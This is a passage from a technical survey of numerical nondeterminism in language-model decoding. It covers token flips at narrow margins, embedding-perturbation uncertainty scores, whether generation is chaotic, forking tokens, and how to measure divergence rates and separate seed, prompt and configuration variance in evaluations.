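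Large perturbations also create many branches where the original choice was not a near-tie, because they can promote tokens that were never close to being chosen. In the main experiment, the new token was among the reference run's top five alternatives in only about 70% of branches, whereas the flips that batching caused in Chu and colleagues' tests were mostly swaps between the top two tokens.

### Extending the test to sampling

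Shimao and Khern-am-nuai used only greedy decoding. With sampling, the experimenter would have to use the same random draws in the reference and injected runs. This would mean storing the Gumbel noise from the reference run, checking that the zero-dose replay reproduces the sampled text from that noise, and reusing the noise at the same positions in the injected run.

Repeating this with many seeds gives each position a probability of branching instead of a yes or no. As in the earlier comparison of coupled runs, positions with narrow margins would branch less often than under greedy decoding, and positions with wide margins would sometimes branch. The experimenter should still choose positions by the margin between logits, because whether the noised scores happen to be close depends more on the seed than on the model.

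The noise can also be recovered for a text when none was recorded. Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise at random from the values that would have produced the observed tokens. If the text has A at the three-token step, the algorithm draws noise for A, B and C on the condition that A has the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to rewrite student essays towards a different grade while keeping them close to the originals.

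Using the same random draws does not guarantee the same results if the numerics still vary. Matteson estimated whether a token had helped or hurt the final answer by comparing matching continuations with the same seeds, mostly at temperature 0.7. Two identical passes gave different results for 9% to 23% of the estimates that counted.

### Scoring tokens by perturbing embeddings

A related method adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to find the doubtful steps in a chain of reasoning. They keep the finished response fixed and measure how much noise in the preceding text's embeddings changes the probability of each token. They don't decode again, so the method doesn't test whether runs diverge.

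For the random version, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to all the embeddings, in the question and the response, and repeat this 20 times. The score of token $x_t$ is the variance of its log-probability:

$$\text{Pert}(x_t) = \text{Var}\left[\log P(x_t \mid \text{noisy embeddings of the earlier tokens})\right]$$

A token's probability depends only on what comes before it, so each pass through the model scores every token in the response. For small noise, a token's score is roughly the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient, so it measures how steeply the token's probability depends on the earlier text.

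The adversarial version shifts every number in the embeddings by 0.0001 in the direction that lowers the probability of the whole response, instead of adding random noise. A token's score is how much its own log-probability falls. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adversarial version took 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.90 for the random version and 12.79 to generate the response.

One of the paper's examples shows what perturbing activations adds to ordinary token probabilities. A model tracking players who swap positions wrote "Claire is now left midfielder" when the correct word was "right", and it gave "left" a probability of 0.773. Soon after, it began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. A search for improbable tokens would flag "At". But under one perturbation, "At" fell only to 0.248, while "left" fell to 0.696 and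 "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295.

To test the scores, Wen and colleagues collected 300 responses with reasoning errors from each of three models in each of two subjects, and had GPT-5.6 mark the first wrong sentence in each response. A human checker agreed with 93.9% of the marks in a sample of 180. The table gives the share of responses in which the marked sentence was among the 10% of sentences that each method rated most uncertain.

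| Method | Llama, maths | Qwen, maths | Mistral, maths | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Mistral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |
| Random perturbation | 40% | 33% | 31% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Noise on the model's weights (TokUR) | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Probability, adjusted for synonyms (CCP) | 20% | 31% | 21% | 27% | 30% | 20% |
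| Lowest token probability | 19% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 15% |

Guessing would score a little over 10%, because each method flags at least one sentence even in a short response. The adversarial version scores much higher and beats the alternatives in every comparison, although its lead over CCP for Qwen on mathematics is within the margin of error. It still misses the first error in more than half of the responses.

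The scores also reflect some seed variance. A sentence that is sensitive to small perturbations is more likely to go wrong under another seed, even if it was right the first time. Wen and colleagues tested this on responses that had no wrong steps, to questions on which the model's sampled answers often disagreed. They regenerated each flagged sentence ten times. For Llama on mathematics, the sentence that the adversarial version flagged as riskiest was wrong in 31% of regenerations on average, compared with 22% for the one flagged by the lowest-probability method.

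The scores are meant to direct a reviewer to the sentences most worth checking. In a simulation with GPT-5.6 as the reviewer, checking the top-ranked 10% of sentences in doubtful responses raised Llama's accuracy on 100 precalculus questions from 43% with majority voting to 51%. Choosing the sentences by lowest probability left it at 43%. When the reviewer checked 20%, both methods reached 54%. The experiment did not test randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the scores and how much from having a stronger model check the work.

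*NoisyCoconut* (2026) injects noise into a model's hidden states to produce several reasoning paths, and treats agreement between the paths as a sign that their answer is reliable. The system can decline to answer when the paths disagree, which raises accuracy on the questions it does answer.

Neither use works for an error that persists under perturbation. In one of Wen and colleagues' failures, Qwen drew a false conclusion about the order of some vehicles, and several harmless tokens scored higher than the wrong one. Their method also did poorly at finding false claims in short biographies. The adversarial version scored 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a method that compares several sampled responses scored 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts may depend only weakly on the preceding text, in which case perturbing that text would reveal little.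 They also warn that their method's scores rank sentences within one response and may not be comparable between responses, so a fixed cut-off would not identify unreliable answers.

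## What happens after the first different token

Wen and colleagues kept the text fixed while they perturbed its embeddings. If the model instead decodes from the perturbed embeddings, its output matches that of the unperturbed run until the two runs choose different tokens. Every later step in each run then depends on the token that run chose.

### The latent phase and the jump

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied both phases in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding. Their prompts asked for long explanations, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added random vectors of a fixed, very small length to the prompt's embeddings and decoded each perturbed copy separately. The length had to fall in a narrow range because FP16 rounding would hide a smaller perturbation and a larger one would change the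 first token.

Within one pass through the model, the perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Attention and feed-forward layers can both magnify a change, while normalisation counteracts this. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the perturbation shrinks in the last layers because the model is settling on a next token, though they did not test this. They found the same pattern across layers in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, but their main results on generated text come only from the DeepSeek model.

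About 90% of pairs of runs followed a "latent-then-jump" pattern. At first both runs chose the same tokens and differed only in their hidden states and caches. The distance between their latest hidden states sometimes shrank during this period. When the runs first chose different tokens, the distance rose sharply and then levelled off.

The sharpness of the jump is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. After a flip, the two runs process different words at the same position, and Jaca and colleagues note that a token's hidden state mainly holds information about that token. The distance would therefore jump even if one run wrote "car" and the other "automobile". When the researchers compared vectors of whole sentences instead, the distance grew more gradually.

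A perturbed prompt can affect later positions only through attention. To test attention's role, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to the most recent $w$ tokens and recorded when the runs first diverged.

- With $w=1$, each token attends only to itself, and the runs never diverged.
- With very small windows, they diverged almost at once.
- With intermediate windows, they did not diverge within the length tested.
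- With windows large enough to keep the prompt in view, they diverged again, but later.

According to Jaca and colleagues, intermediate windows are stable because the many tokens in the window weaken the perturbation's effect at first, and by the time the prompt has left the window, both runs have filled it with identical tokens. The perturbation lasts somewhat longer than that, because the first generated tokens still carry it in their hidden states and later tokens attend to them. But it moves up a layer each time it passes to later tokens this way, so in this 28-layer model it is gone after at most about 28 window lengths if the two runs' tokens are still identical by then.

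The experiment mostly confirms what the architecture already implies. Its detailed results are hard to interpret because a model trained with full attention probably generates different text when it can attend to only a few tokens, and this changes the margins.

### Whether "chaos" is the right word

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially:

$$\lVert \delta(t) \rVert \approx \lVert \delta(0) \rVert \, e^{\lambda t}$$

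Here $\delta(t)$ is the difference between two trajectories after $t$ steps, and $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a difference doubles about every 7 steps and grows a millionfold in 138. A positive exponent for arbitrarily small starting differences is the standard sign of chaos. The growth eventually stops because the trajectories stay within a limited region, so researchers estimate a finite-time exponent from the steps before it stops.

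Jaca and colleagues fitted this curve to their pairs of runs, but the fit was usually poor because the distance hardly grows before the flip and then jumps. So they also use the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until two runs first differ, which they consider more robust. They still conclude that the model shows signs of chaos, partly because its hidden states return close to earlier ones in patterns that resemble those of known chaotic systems.

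The main difficulty is that greedy decoding has a threshold, which a better curve fit would not remove. Suppose the narrowest margin in a run of 1,000 tokens is 0.01. By the bound derived earlier, a perturbation that changes every logit by less than 0.005 leaves all 1,000 tokens the same. With exact arithmetic, a small enough change to the prompt's embeddings always stays below this limit, so arbitrarily small differences do not grow into different texts over a fixed length without exact ties.

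Longer texts contain narrower margins, so the threshold falls with length. How fast it falls would help distinguish chaos from a simpler process in which a perturbation stays about the same size until it reaches a margin narrow enough to flip. If perturbations grow exponentially, halving the initial perturbation delays the first divergence by a fixed number of tokens, $\ln 2 / \lambda$. If they don't grow, halving the perturbation roughly doubles the number of tokens before the first divergence, because margins below half the width are about half as common.

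In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the first divergence came about six times later on average with FP16 than with BF16, which rounds eight times more coarsely. A perturbation that does not grow would produce a similar delay, but two averages are not enough to rule out exponential growth.

In the survey *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) lists the exponent of text generation as an open problem and says that nobody has measured it. But the survey's table of concepts marks the "divergence of nearby generations" as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues. Both entries can be right, because observing that runs diverge does not establish an exponential rate. Farid also notes that the state of a generating model is its whole context, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier state. Terms such as "attractor" therefore apply only to the most recent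 stretch of text.

An exponent is easier to define if the model never has to choose a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. At the three-token step, the next input would be 0.490 of A's embedding plus 0.444 of B's and 0.066 of C's. A small change in the logits changes this input slightly and never switches it abruptly from one token to another. Depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector added to the hidden states, the loop either settled into repeating text or wandered with a positive exponent.

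Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops of Qwen2.5-0.5B twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the hardware batched them. The text differed between runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the repeating ones, and the chaotic runs separated at about the step predicted from their exponents. In BF16, nearly all runs separated within one or two steps, including the repeating ones. BF16's larger rounding errors help to explain the faster separation. With an exponent of 0.3, a relative difference of $10^{-16}$ takes about 107 steps to reach 1%, while a BF16-sized difference of 0.4% takes about three.

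These results show what chaos looks like in a language model, but Jones stresses that ordinary generation, where the context keeps growing, is a different system. Ordinary greedy decoding is clearly sensitive to small differences, but no one has yet shown that it is chaotic in the technical sense.

### One flip, many mismatches

After a flip, comparing the two runs position by position says little about how different they are. Suppose the first run writes "The cost is 12 dollars in total." Counting each word, number and full stop as a token, two possible second runs compare as follows:

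| Second run | Positions that differ | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The total cost is 12 dollars. | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| The cost is 21 dollars in total. | 1 of 8 | No |

In the first row, the word "total" comes earlier and shifts everything after it. All six mismatches come from that one change, so counting them as six separate errors would be wrong.

The overcount grows with the length of the text. Suppose two runs have a 0.5% chance of flipping at each position while their text is still identical. If each run is 200 tokens long and all tokens after a flip differ, about 63% of pairs diverge. That is an average of 0.63 flips per pair, but an average of 74 mismatched positions. The apparent error rate is therefore 37% per token, which is 74 times the flip rate.

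To find out whether two versions of a model would also disagree at a later step, an evaluator has to give both the same text up to that point, as the *DiFR* verifier did.

### Finding the tokens that change the outcome

A model working out a 15% discount on an $80 item might write "equals" instead of "is", which changes only the wording. It might add 10% and 5% instead of multiplying by 0.15, which gives the same $12 discount by a different method. Or it might follow a different plan and calculate the price after the discount, which is $68.

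One pair of runs is not enough to tell whether a changed token affected the result, because independently sampled endings can reach different answers by chance. Researchers therefore resample by cutting a response at some point, letting the model finish it many times and recording how often it reaches each answer.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled whole sentences of reasoning. It reports that resampling a calculation usually produced another calculation, while resampling a plan or a recalled fact more often produced a different kind of sentence. At some points, the earlier text constrains the next sentence so strongly that each new sample is closer to a paraphrase than a real alternative.

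In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", single tokens that lead to very different outcomes. At each position in a GPT-3.5 response, they sampled 30 continuations for every possible next token with a probability of at least 5%, then used a second model to extract the final answers. This took about a million tokens per response, so they tested only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

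Forking can be measured in two ways. A change point is a position where the mix of final answers shifts abruptly as the model writes the response. The survival probability is the estimated chance that a sampled run avoids every token that would shift that mix by more than a large, fixed amount.

| Task | Responses with a change point | Average survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
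| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step factual questions) | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story with a given ending | 7% | 27% |

In one HotpotQA response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until token 34. At that token the model wrote "Mia", the start of another actress's name, and almost all continuations from there gave her as the answer. Some forks were at less obvious tokens. In a GSM8K response, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

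The survival figures probably overstate how often this happens. With 30 samples, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, so a few likely ones could dominate the estimate. The coin-flip results are especially hard to reconcile with their report that, in most responses without a change point, the model stayed confident in one answer throughout. If four runs in five contained a token that greatly changed the answer, the final answers should have varied from the start.

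The later paper *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the apparent forking was noise. It used 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 continuations for each likely token, with 1,000 on two of the questions. Resampling was done at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With this many samples, the mix of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at only a few points. Independent sets of samples also converged at almost exactly the rate expected from chance, which suggests that much of the earlier jitter came from using too few samples.

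The number of forks still depends on the cut-off. When an answer is split evenly between two options, two estimates from 200 samples each differ by chance by more than 10 percentage points about 5% of the time, but almost never by more than 20. The analysis of changes above 20 points in *Forking Fast* covers only 21 questions, which suggests that most responses contain no single step that large, at least when 8-billion-parameter models give short answers to multiple-choice questions.

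### Why few tokens matter much

At most steps the model gives one token a very high probability, and choosing that token can hardly change the probability of any final answer. An answer's probability before the step is an average over the possible next tokens, weighted by how likely each one is. If one token has a probability of 98%, it already carries 98% of the weight in that average, so choosing it can change the answer's probability by at most 2 percentage points.

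There is also a limit for the text as a whole. Let $q_t$ be the chance of a right answer given the first $t$ tokens. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample next, $q_{t+1}$ equals $q_t$. The changes from step to step are therefore uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final result, which is either right or wrong:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(q_{t+1}-q_t)^2\right] = q_0(1-q_0) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

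A step that changes the chance by at least 20 percentage points adds at least 0.04 to this sum. Sampled texts can therefore contain at most about six such steps on average, regardless of length. The limit does not apply to greedy text, because it is an average over randomly sampled tokens and greedy decoding always takes the top token.

Many small changes can still add up. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to measure this using questions where a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", makes a model more likely to answer wrongly. The researchers take a response that follows the hint without mentioning it, keep its first few sentences and sample 100 endings. Repeating this with more and more sentences shows how the text gradually shifts the model toward one answer.

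### Narrow margins and important choices

A narrow margin makes a flip more likely, but it gives no information about where the two tokens lead. If the model takes A or B at a near-tie, the average effect of rounding on the outcome depends on two quantities:

$$P(\text{flip}) \times TV(o_A, o_B)$$

Here $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the distributions of final outcomes after A and after B, and $TV$ is the total variation distance between them. The margin affects only the probability of a flip. The distance may be close to 0 if A and B are synonyms, and close to 1 if they are "approve" and "deny".

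Narrow margins are also too common for most of them to mark important choices. Chu and colleagues' threshold for Llama-3.1-8B covered 18.56% of steps, or about 37 in a 200-token text. By the limit above, on average no more than about six steps in a sampled text can change the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points. The two figures come from different kinds of decoding, but the gap between them is large.

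An important choice can also have a fairly wide margin. On a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an expression that equals 8.9, the right answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, a margin of about 0.62. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batch test, no token with a margin above 0.05 flipped, so with batch effects of that size, greedy decoding would repeat this error on every run. Sampling with different seeds would often avoid it.

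### Whether runs come back together

With full attention, two runs cannot return to the same internal state after their first different token, because the different tokens stay in their contexts. They can still produce the same sentence later or reach the same conclusion. Bigelow and colleagues say that many paths "end in similar places", but they did not measure how often or how soon this happens.

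The other evidence is indirect. When Xin and colleagues changed the batch size, far more texts changed than answers, and most of the branches followed in Shimao and Khern-am-nuai's committee left the final decision the same. These results don't show whether the runs diverged in substance and later converged, or differed only in wording. An experimenter could find out by resampling both runs from several points after the changed token. If the chance of a right answer is 80% in one run and 50% in the other just after that token, but 75% in both a few paragraphs later, the token no longer affects the odds.

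Runs can also converge because both fall into repetition loops. Farid found that when GPT-2 entered such a loop, the narrowest margin in each cycle grew over the first three or four repetitions, then levelled off at a median of 4.2. Rounding would almost never flip a token at that margin, so the repeated text is very stable, though useless.

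## Computing divergence rates and separating them from seed variance

The point at which two runs diverge, whether token 40 or token 400, does not determine whether they reach the same answer. Counts of diverging runs, changed tokens and changed answers can therefore rank the same two models differently. Each count depends on the number of tokens the evaluator compared.

### Five measures

Suppose an evaluator runs each of $n$ prompts twice and compares the two texts token by token, treating the end of a text as a token. For prompt $i$, the first divergence is the first position where the texts $x_i$ and $y_i$ differ:

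$$\tau_i = \min\{t : x_{i,t} \neq y_{i,t}\}$$

If the texts never differ, $\tau_i$ is infinite. If $T_i$ is the number of positions available for comparison, the flip rate is

$$r = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \tau_i \le T_i}{\sum_i \min(\tau_i, T_i)}$$

The divergence rate within $T$ tokens and the answer disagreement rate are

$$D(T) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \tau_i \le T}{n} \qquad A = \frac{\text{number of pairs with different final answers}}{n}$$

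The distance between meanings requires a second model that turns each text into a vector $e$ representing its meaning. A common choice is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, averaged over prompts:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1 - \cos\bigl(e(x_i), e(y_i)\bigr)\right]$$

For example, suppose an evaluator has four pairs of 100-token texts. One pair diverges at token 20, one at token 60, and two never diverge. The evaluator compares 20 + 60 + 100 + 100 = 280 positions and finds two flips, so the flip rate is 0.71%. The divergence rate is 50%. If one of the two diverging pairs gives different answers, the answer disagreement rate is 25%.

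The flip rate counts a harmless change of wording as much as one that reverses a decision. The position of the first divergence doesn't measure how much the outputs differ afterward. *Divergence Timing and Cumulative Disagreement under KV-Cache Eviction* (Luo and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a reference model always writes 0 and two altered models each start with a 1 with probability $\varepsilon$. After that 1, the first altered model returns to zeros and the second continues with ones. Their first divergences have the same distribution, but over $H$ tokens the expected share of mismatched positions is $\varepsilon/H$ for the first model and $\varepsilon$ for the second.

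The position of the first divergence also depends on the task. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), which tests how the date in a system prompt affects answers, compares first divergences only within a task. A multiple-choice letter comes within the first three tokens, so outputs that give different letters must diverge by the third token.

The divergence rate counts a change of wording the same as a change of content. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tried all 720 orders of adding up the six expert outputs for each token at one layer of a mixture-of-experts model. For a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend phoned yesterday", the 720 orders gave 360 classes of numerical result but only six different eight-token continuations. Of these classes, 202 led to a story about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else. The rate also misses differences in the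 cache that have not yet changed a token.

The answer disagreement rate doesn't show which answer is right, and it counts two runs as agreeing when they make the same mistake. The distance between meanings can miss a small but decisive change, because "12 dollars" and "21 dollars" may have very similar vectors. To interpret this distance, the evaluator also needs to know how far apart two paraphrases of the same answer usually are.

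Papers use different names for these measures. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) calls first divergence the "flip index", and Yuan and colleagues call it the "divergence index". *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports a normalised divergence score, in which a higher value means the texts stayed the same for longer.

The divergence rate also depends on the number of runs. Yuan and colleagues count a problem as diverging if any two of 12 outputs differ. If 11 outputs agree and one does not, the problem counts as diverging, although only 11 of the 66 pairs differ. Their BF16 rate of 99.6% is therefore not comparable with a divergence rate from two runs.

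### Why the count stops at the first flip

Chu and colleagues decode each request in a batch and compare the output with a reproducible reference run. They count only "synchronous" positions, those with no earlier difference between the two outputs. Later mismatches mostly follow from the changed text, so they do not measure the effect of the batch.

Luo and Yu measured how much the mismatches after the first divergence can inflate a count. They deleted part of the key-value cache after the model had read the prompt, which is a much larger disturbance than rounding, and compared coupled runs over 128 tokens. Once two runs had diverged, 90% to 96% of their later positions differed. In four comparisons between methods of choosing which cache entries to keep, 85% to 90% of the gap in total mismatches came from how much of the text followed the first divergence. A count of all mismatched positions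 therefore mostly reflects when the runs diverged.

The table gives Chu and colleagues' flip rates for five models on MATH500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K and HumanEval. The last two columns describe MarginGate, their method for repairing flips.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | Margin that triggers a check | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36% | 0.45% | 0.59% | 1 | 4.90% |
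| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.51% | 4 | 18.56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 0.86% | 1.27% | 8 | 29.15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.84% | 4 | 15.05% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 1.02% | 1.09% | 16 | 49.50% |

Most of these tests filled the batch with copies of one prompt. With different prompts in the batch, Llama-3.1-8B's rate on MATH500 was 0.53% instead of 0.48%, so using copies seems to make little difference there.

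MarginGate recomputes a step with reproducible kernels when the step's margin falls below a threshold. If the recomputation produces a different token, the server uses it and replaces the keys and values at that position only.

The thresholds in the table are the smallest tested at which every MATH500 output matched the reference. All the published shares of matching outputs are multiples of 1/120, which suggests about 120 outputs per setting. Finding no mismatch in 120 outputs is compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 2.5%.

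The thresholds are also higher than the safe bound suggests. The largest logit change Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, so a margin of about 1.8 should have ruled out flips. With a threshold of 2, 1.7% of outputs still differed, which means some steps must have had larger changes than the calibration found. For the DeepSeek model, a margin of 16 means odds of about nine million to one between the top two tokens, which is further evidence that not all of its flips happen at near-ties.

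On Llama-3.1-8B with a batch of eight, MarginGate, which checks only some steps, added 29% to the running time, while LLM-42, which checks every token, added 65%.

### From a flip rate to a divergence rate

Suppose two runs flip with probability $r$ at each position where their text is still identical. They agree on the first token with probability $1-r$, on the first two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and on the first $T$ with probability $(1-r)^T$. The divergence rate is therefore

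$$D(T) = 1 - (1-r)^T$$

With Llama-3.1-8B's rate on MATH500, $r = 0.0048$, this gives:

| Tokens compared | Divergence rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 21% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 144 | 50% |
| 500 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

At 500 tokens, the lowest and highest flip rates in the previous table, 0.32% and 1.27%, give divergence rates of 80% and 99.8%. Most outputs of this length therefore diverge, even though more than 98% of individual steps are stable.

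Divergence rates at different lengths are therefore not comparable. A model that diverges on 38% of 100-token answers and one that diverges on 91% of 500-token answers may have the same flip rate. If the rate is constant, an evaluator can recover it with

$$r = 1 - (1-D)^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ has to be the number of tokens compared, not the token limit, because most answers may stop at 200 tokens even when the limit is 1,024.

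### When the rate is not constant

The formula assumes the same flip probability at every position and on every prompt. This assumption could fail if numerical errors built up and made flips more likely later in a text, but Chu and colleagues found no sign of this. In all five models, the difference between the batched and reference caches stayed about the same size until the first flip. On Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, it then jumped by a factor of more than 40. The steady difference before the flip is also evidence against exponential growth of rounding errors during ordinary greedy decoding, at least over texts of this length.

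Variation between prompts is a more serious problem. Suppose half the prompts never flip and half flip at 0.96% of positions, so the average is still 0.48%. Over 500 tokens, none of the first group diverges and 99% of the second does. About 50% of all prompts therefore diverge, but the formula gives 91% when applied to the average rate.

Pooling the positions doesn't fully correct this. In the example, each stable prompt contributes 500 positions to the denominator, while each unstable one contributes about 103 before it flips. The pooled flip rate is therefore 0.16%, and the formula predicts 56%, still above the true 50%.

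If the rate varies by position, each position needs its own probability $r_t$, which survival analysis calls the hazard:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t) \qquad D(T) = 1 - S(T)$$

$S(T)$ is the share of pairs that are still identical after $T$ tokens, and plotting it against $T$ gives a survival curve. The term $r_t$ is the average flip probability among pairs that are still identical at position $t$, so it usually falls as pairs from the least stable prompts diverge and leave the average.

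Luo and Yu's results for Llama-3.1-8B show the difference this makes. SnapKV uses attention to choose which cache entries to keep.

| Cache entries kept | Diverged by token 32 | Constant-rate prediction for token 128 | Diverged by token 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, chosen by SnapKV | 61.1% | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| Half, mostly the most recent | 90.8% | over 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 512, chosen by SnapKV | 92.4% | over 99.9% | 98.1% |

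When SnapKV kept half the cache, the average hazard was about 2.9% over the first 32 tokens and 1.7% over the next 96. Short answers may explain part of the drop, because they cannot diverge after both runs have ended.

A survival curve also includes pairs that never diverge, which the average position of first divergence leaves out. For example, Yuan and colleagues' average of token 1,826 for FP32 covers only the few problems on which FP32 outputs differed. If fewer than half the pairs diverge, the median is undefined, but the curve still shows how many had diverged by each length.

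The divergence curve depends on how finished texts are counted. Suppose 30 of 100 pairs diverge within 100 tokens, 40 finish identically at token 100, and 15 of the remaining 30 diverge by token 200. By then, 45% of all pairs have diverged. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual method in survival analysis, would remove the finished pairs from the count and multiply the survival rates of the two periods, 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, for a divergence rate of 65%. This estimates how many pairs would have diverged if the finished texts had continued and behaved like the others. The estimator is useful for pairs cut off by a token limit, but the 45% figure is the right measure of how often users would see different text.

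### Separating prompts, seeds and numerics

The spread of a score usually has several causes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, starts from the law of total variance. For a score $Y$ on prompt $x$ with seed $s$,

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_x\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[Y]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\text{Var}_s(Y)\bigr]$$

The first term is the variance between prompts, which arises because some are harder than others. The second is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) applies the same law to hardware and software configurations, splitting the variance of a benchmark score into variance within configurations and variance between them.

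Separating all three causes requires a crossed design, in which the evaluator runs every prompt with every seed in every configuration. For prompt $p$, seed $s$ and configuration $c$, the score is

$$Y_{psc} = \mu + P_p + S_{ps} + C_c + (PC)_{pc} + (SC)_{psc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $P$ the prompt's difficulty, $S$ the effect of the seed and $C$ the average effect of the configuration. $PC$ is a configuration effect that varies by prompt, and $SC$ is an effect that depends on the combination of seed and configuration. The seed effect has a separate value for each prompt because there is no reason to expect a seed that helps on one prompt to help on the next.

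Here is a small example with two configurations, X and Y, where 1 means a correct answer:

| Prompt | Seed 1, X | Seed 1, Y | Seed 2, X | Seed 2, Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 20 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance of the five prompt averages is 0.10. Correctness depends only on the seed for prompt 2, only on the configuration for prompt 3, and on the combination of the two for prompt 4. Each of these three prompts has a variance of 0.25, which contributes 0.05 to the total when averaged over five prompts.

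| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.10 | 40% |
| Seed | 0.05 | 20% |
| Configuration, same effect on every prompt | 0.01 | 4% |
| Configuration, effect varying by prompt | 0.04 | 16% |
| Seed and configuration together | 0.05 | 20% |

The 0.01 comes from the gap between the configurations' overall scores, 60% for X and 40% for Y.

Seed variance is 0.10 in this example, because prompts 2 and 4 both vary with the seed. Numerical variance is also 0.10, from prompts 3 and 4. Adding both to the prompt variance gives 0.30, which is more than the total variance because the sum counts prompt 4 twice. Seed variance and numerical variance therefore can't simply be added.

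Prompt 4 shows what can happen when rounding separates two sampled runs with the same seed. After the first flip, the same random draws apply to different text, so changing the configuration has much the same effect as changing the seed. Yuan and colleagues' sampled runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 competition problems fit this pattern. In FP32, the average score was the same in all six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation of the average score across configurations was 0.71 percentage points with 16 runs per problem and 0.18 with 64. Differences between random draws average out over more runs, whereas a configuration that made the model worse would continue to score lower.

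The shares in the small example describe those 20 answers exactly, but they would be poor estimates for other prompts and seeds. Suppose every prompt has a 50% chance of a correct answer and the evaluator runs each one twice. A quarter of the prompts will score 0, half will score 0.5 and a quarter will score 1. The prompt averages have a variance of 0.125, although the prompts are equally hard. To remove this noise, the evaluator has to subtract the within-prompt variance divided by the number of runs. In a balanced design, the usual analysis-of-variance formulas do this, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that they agree with the standard likelihood-based estimates.

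A study that runs each prompt only once can't make this correction. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to changes in the prompt, therefore treats its estimate of prompt variance as an upper bound, since the estimate may include variation between runs.

The share of variance from each source depends on the outcome measured as well as the model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% of the variance in originality to repeated runs of the same model and prompt, and 36% to differences between prompts. For fluency, repeated runs account for 34% and prompts for 4%.

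With $n$ prompts, $K$ seeds and $M$ configurations, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{nK} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{PC}^2}{nM} + \frac{\sigma_{SC}^2}{nKM}$$

More seeds reduce only the second and last terms. More prompts reduce every term except the third, so a larger benchmark does not correct for a configuration that lowers every score. The formula also treats the configurations as a random sample from those of interest. If the evaluator chose them deliberately, reporting each configuration's result separately is better. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this for fixed choices such as the model, temperature and scoring method.

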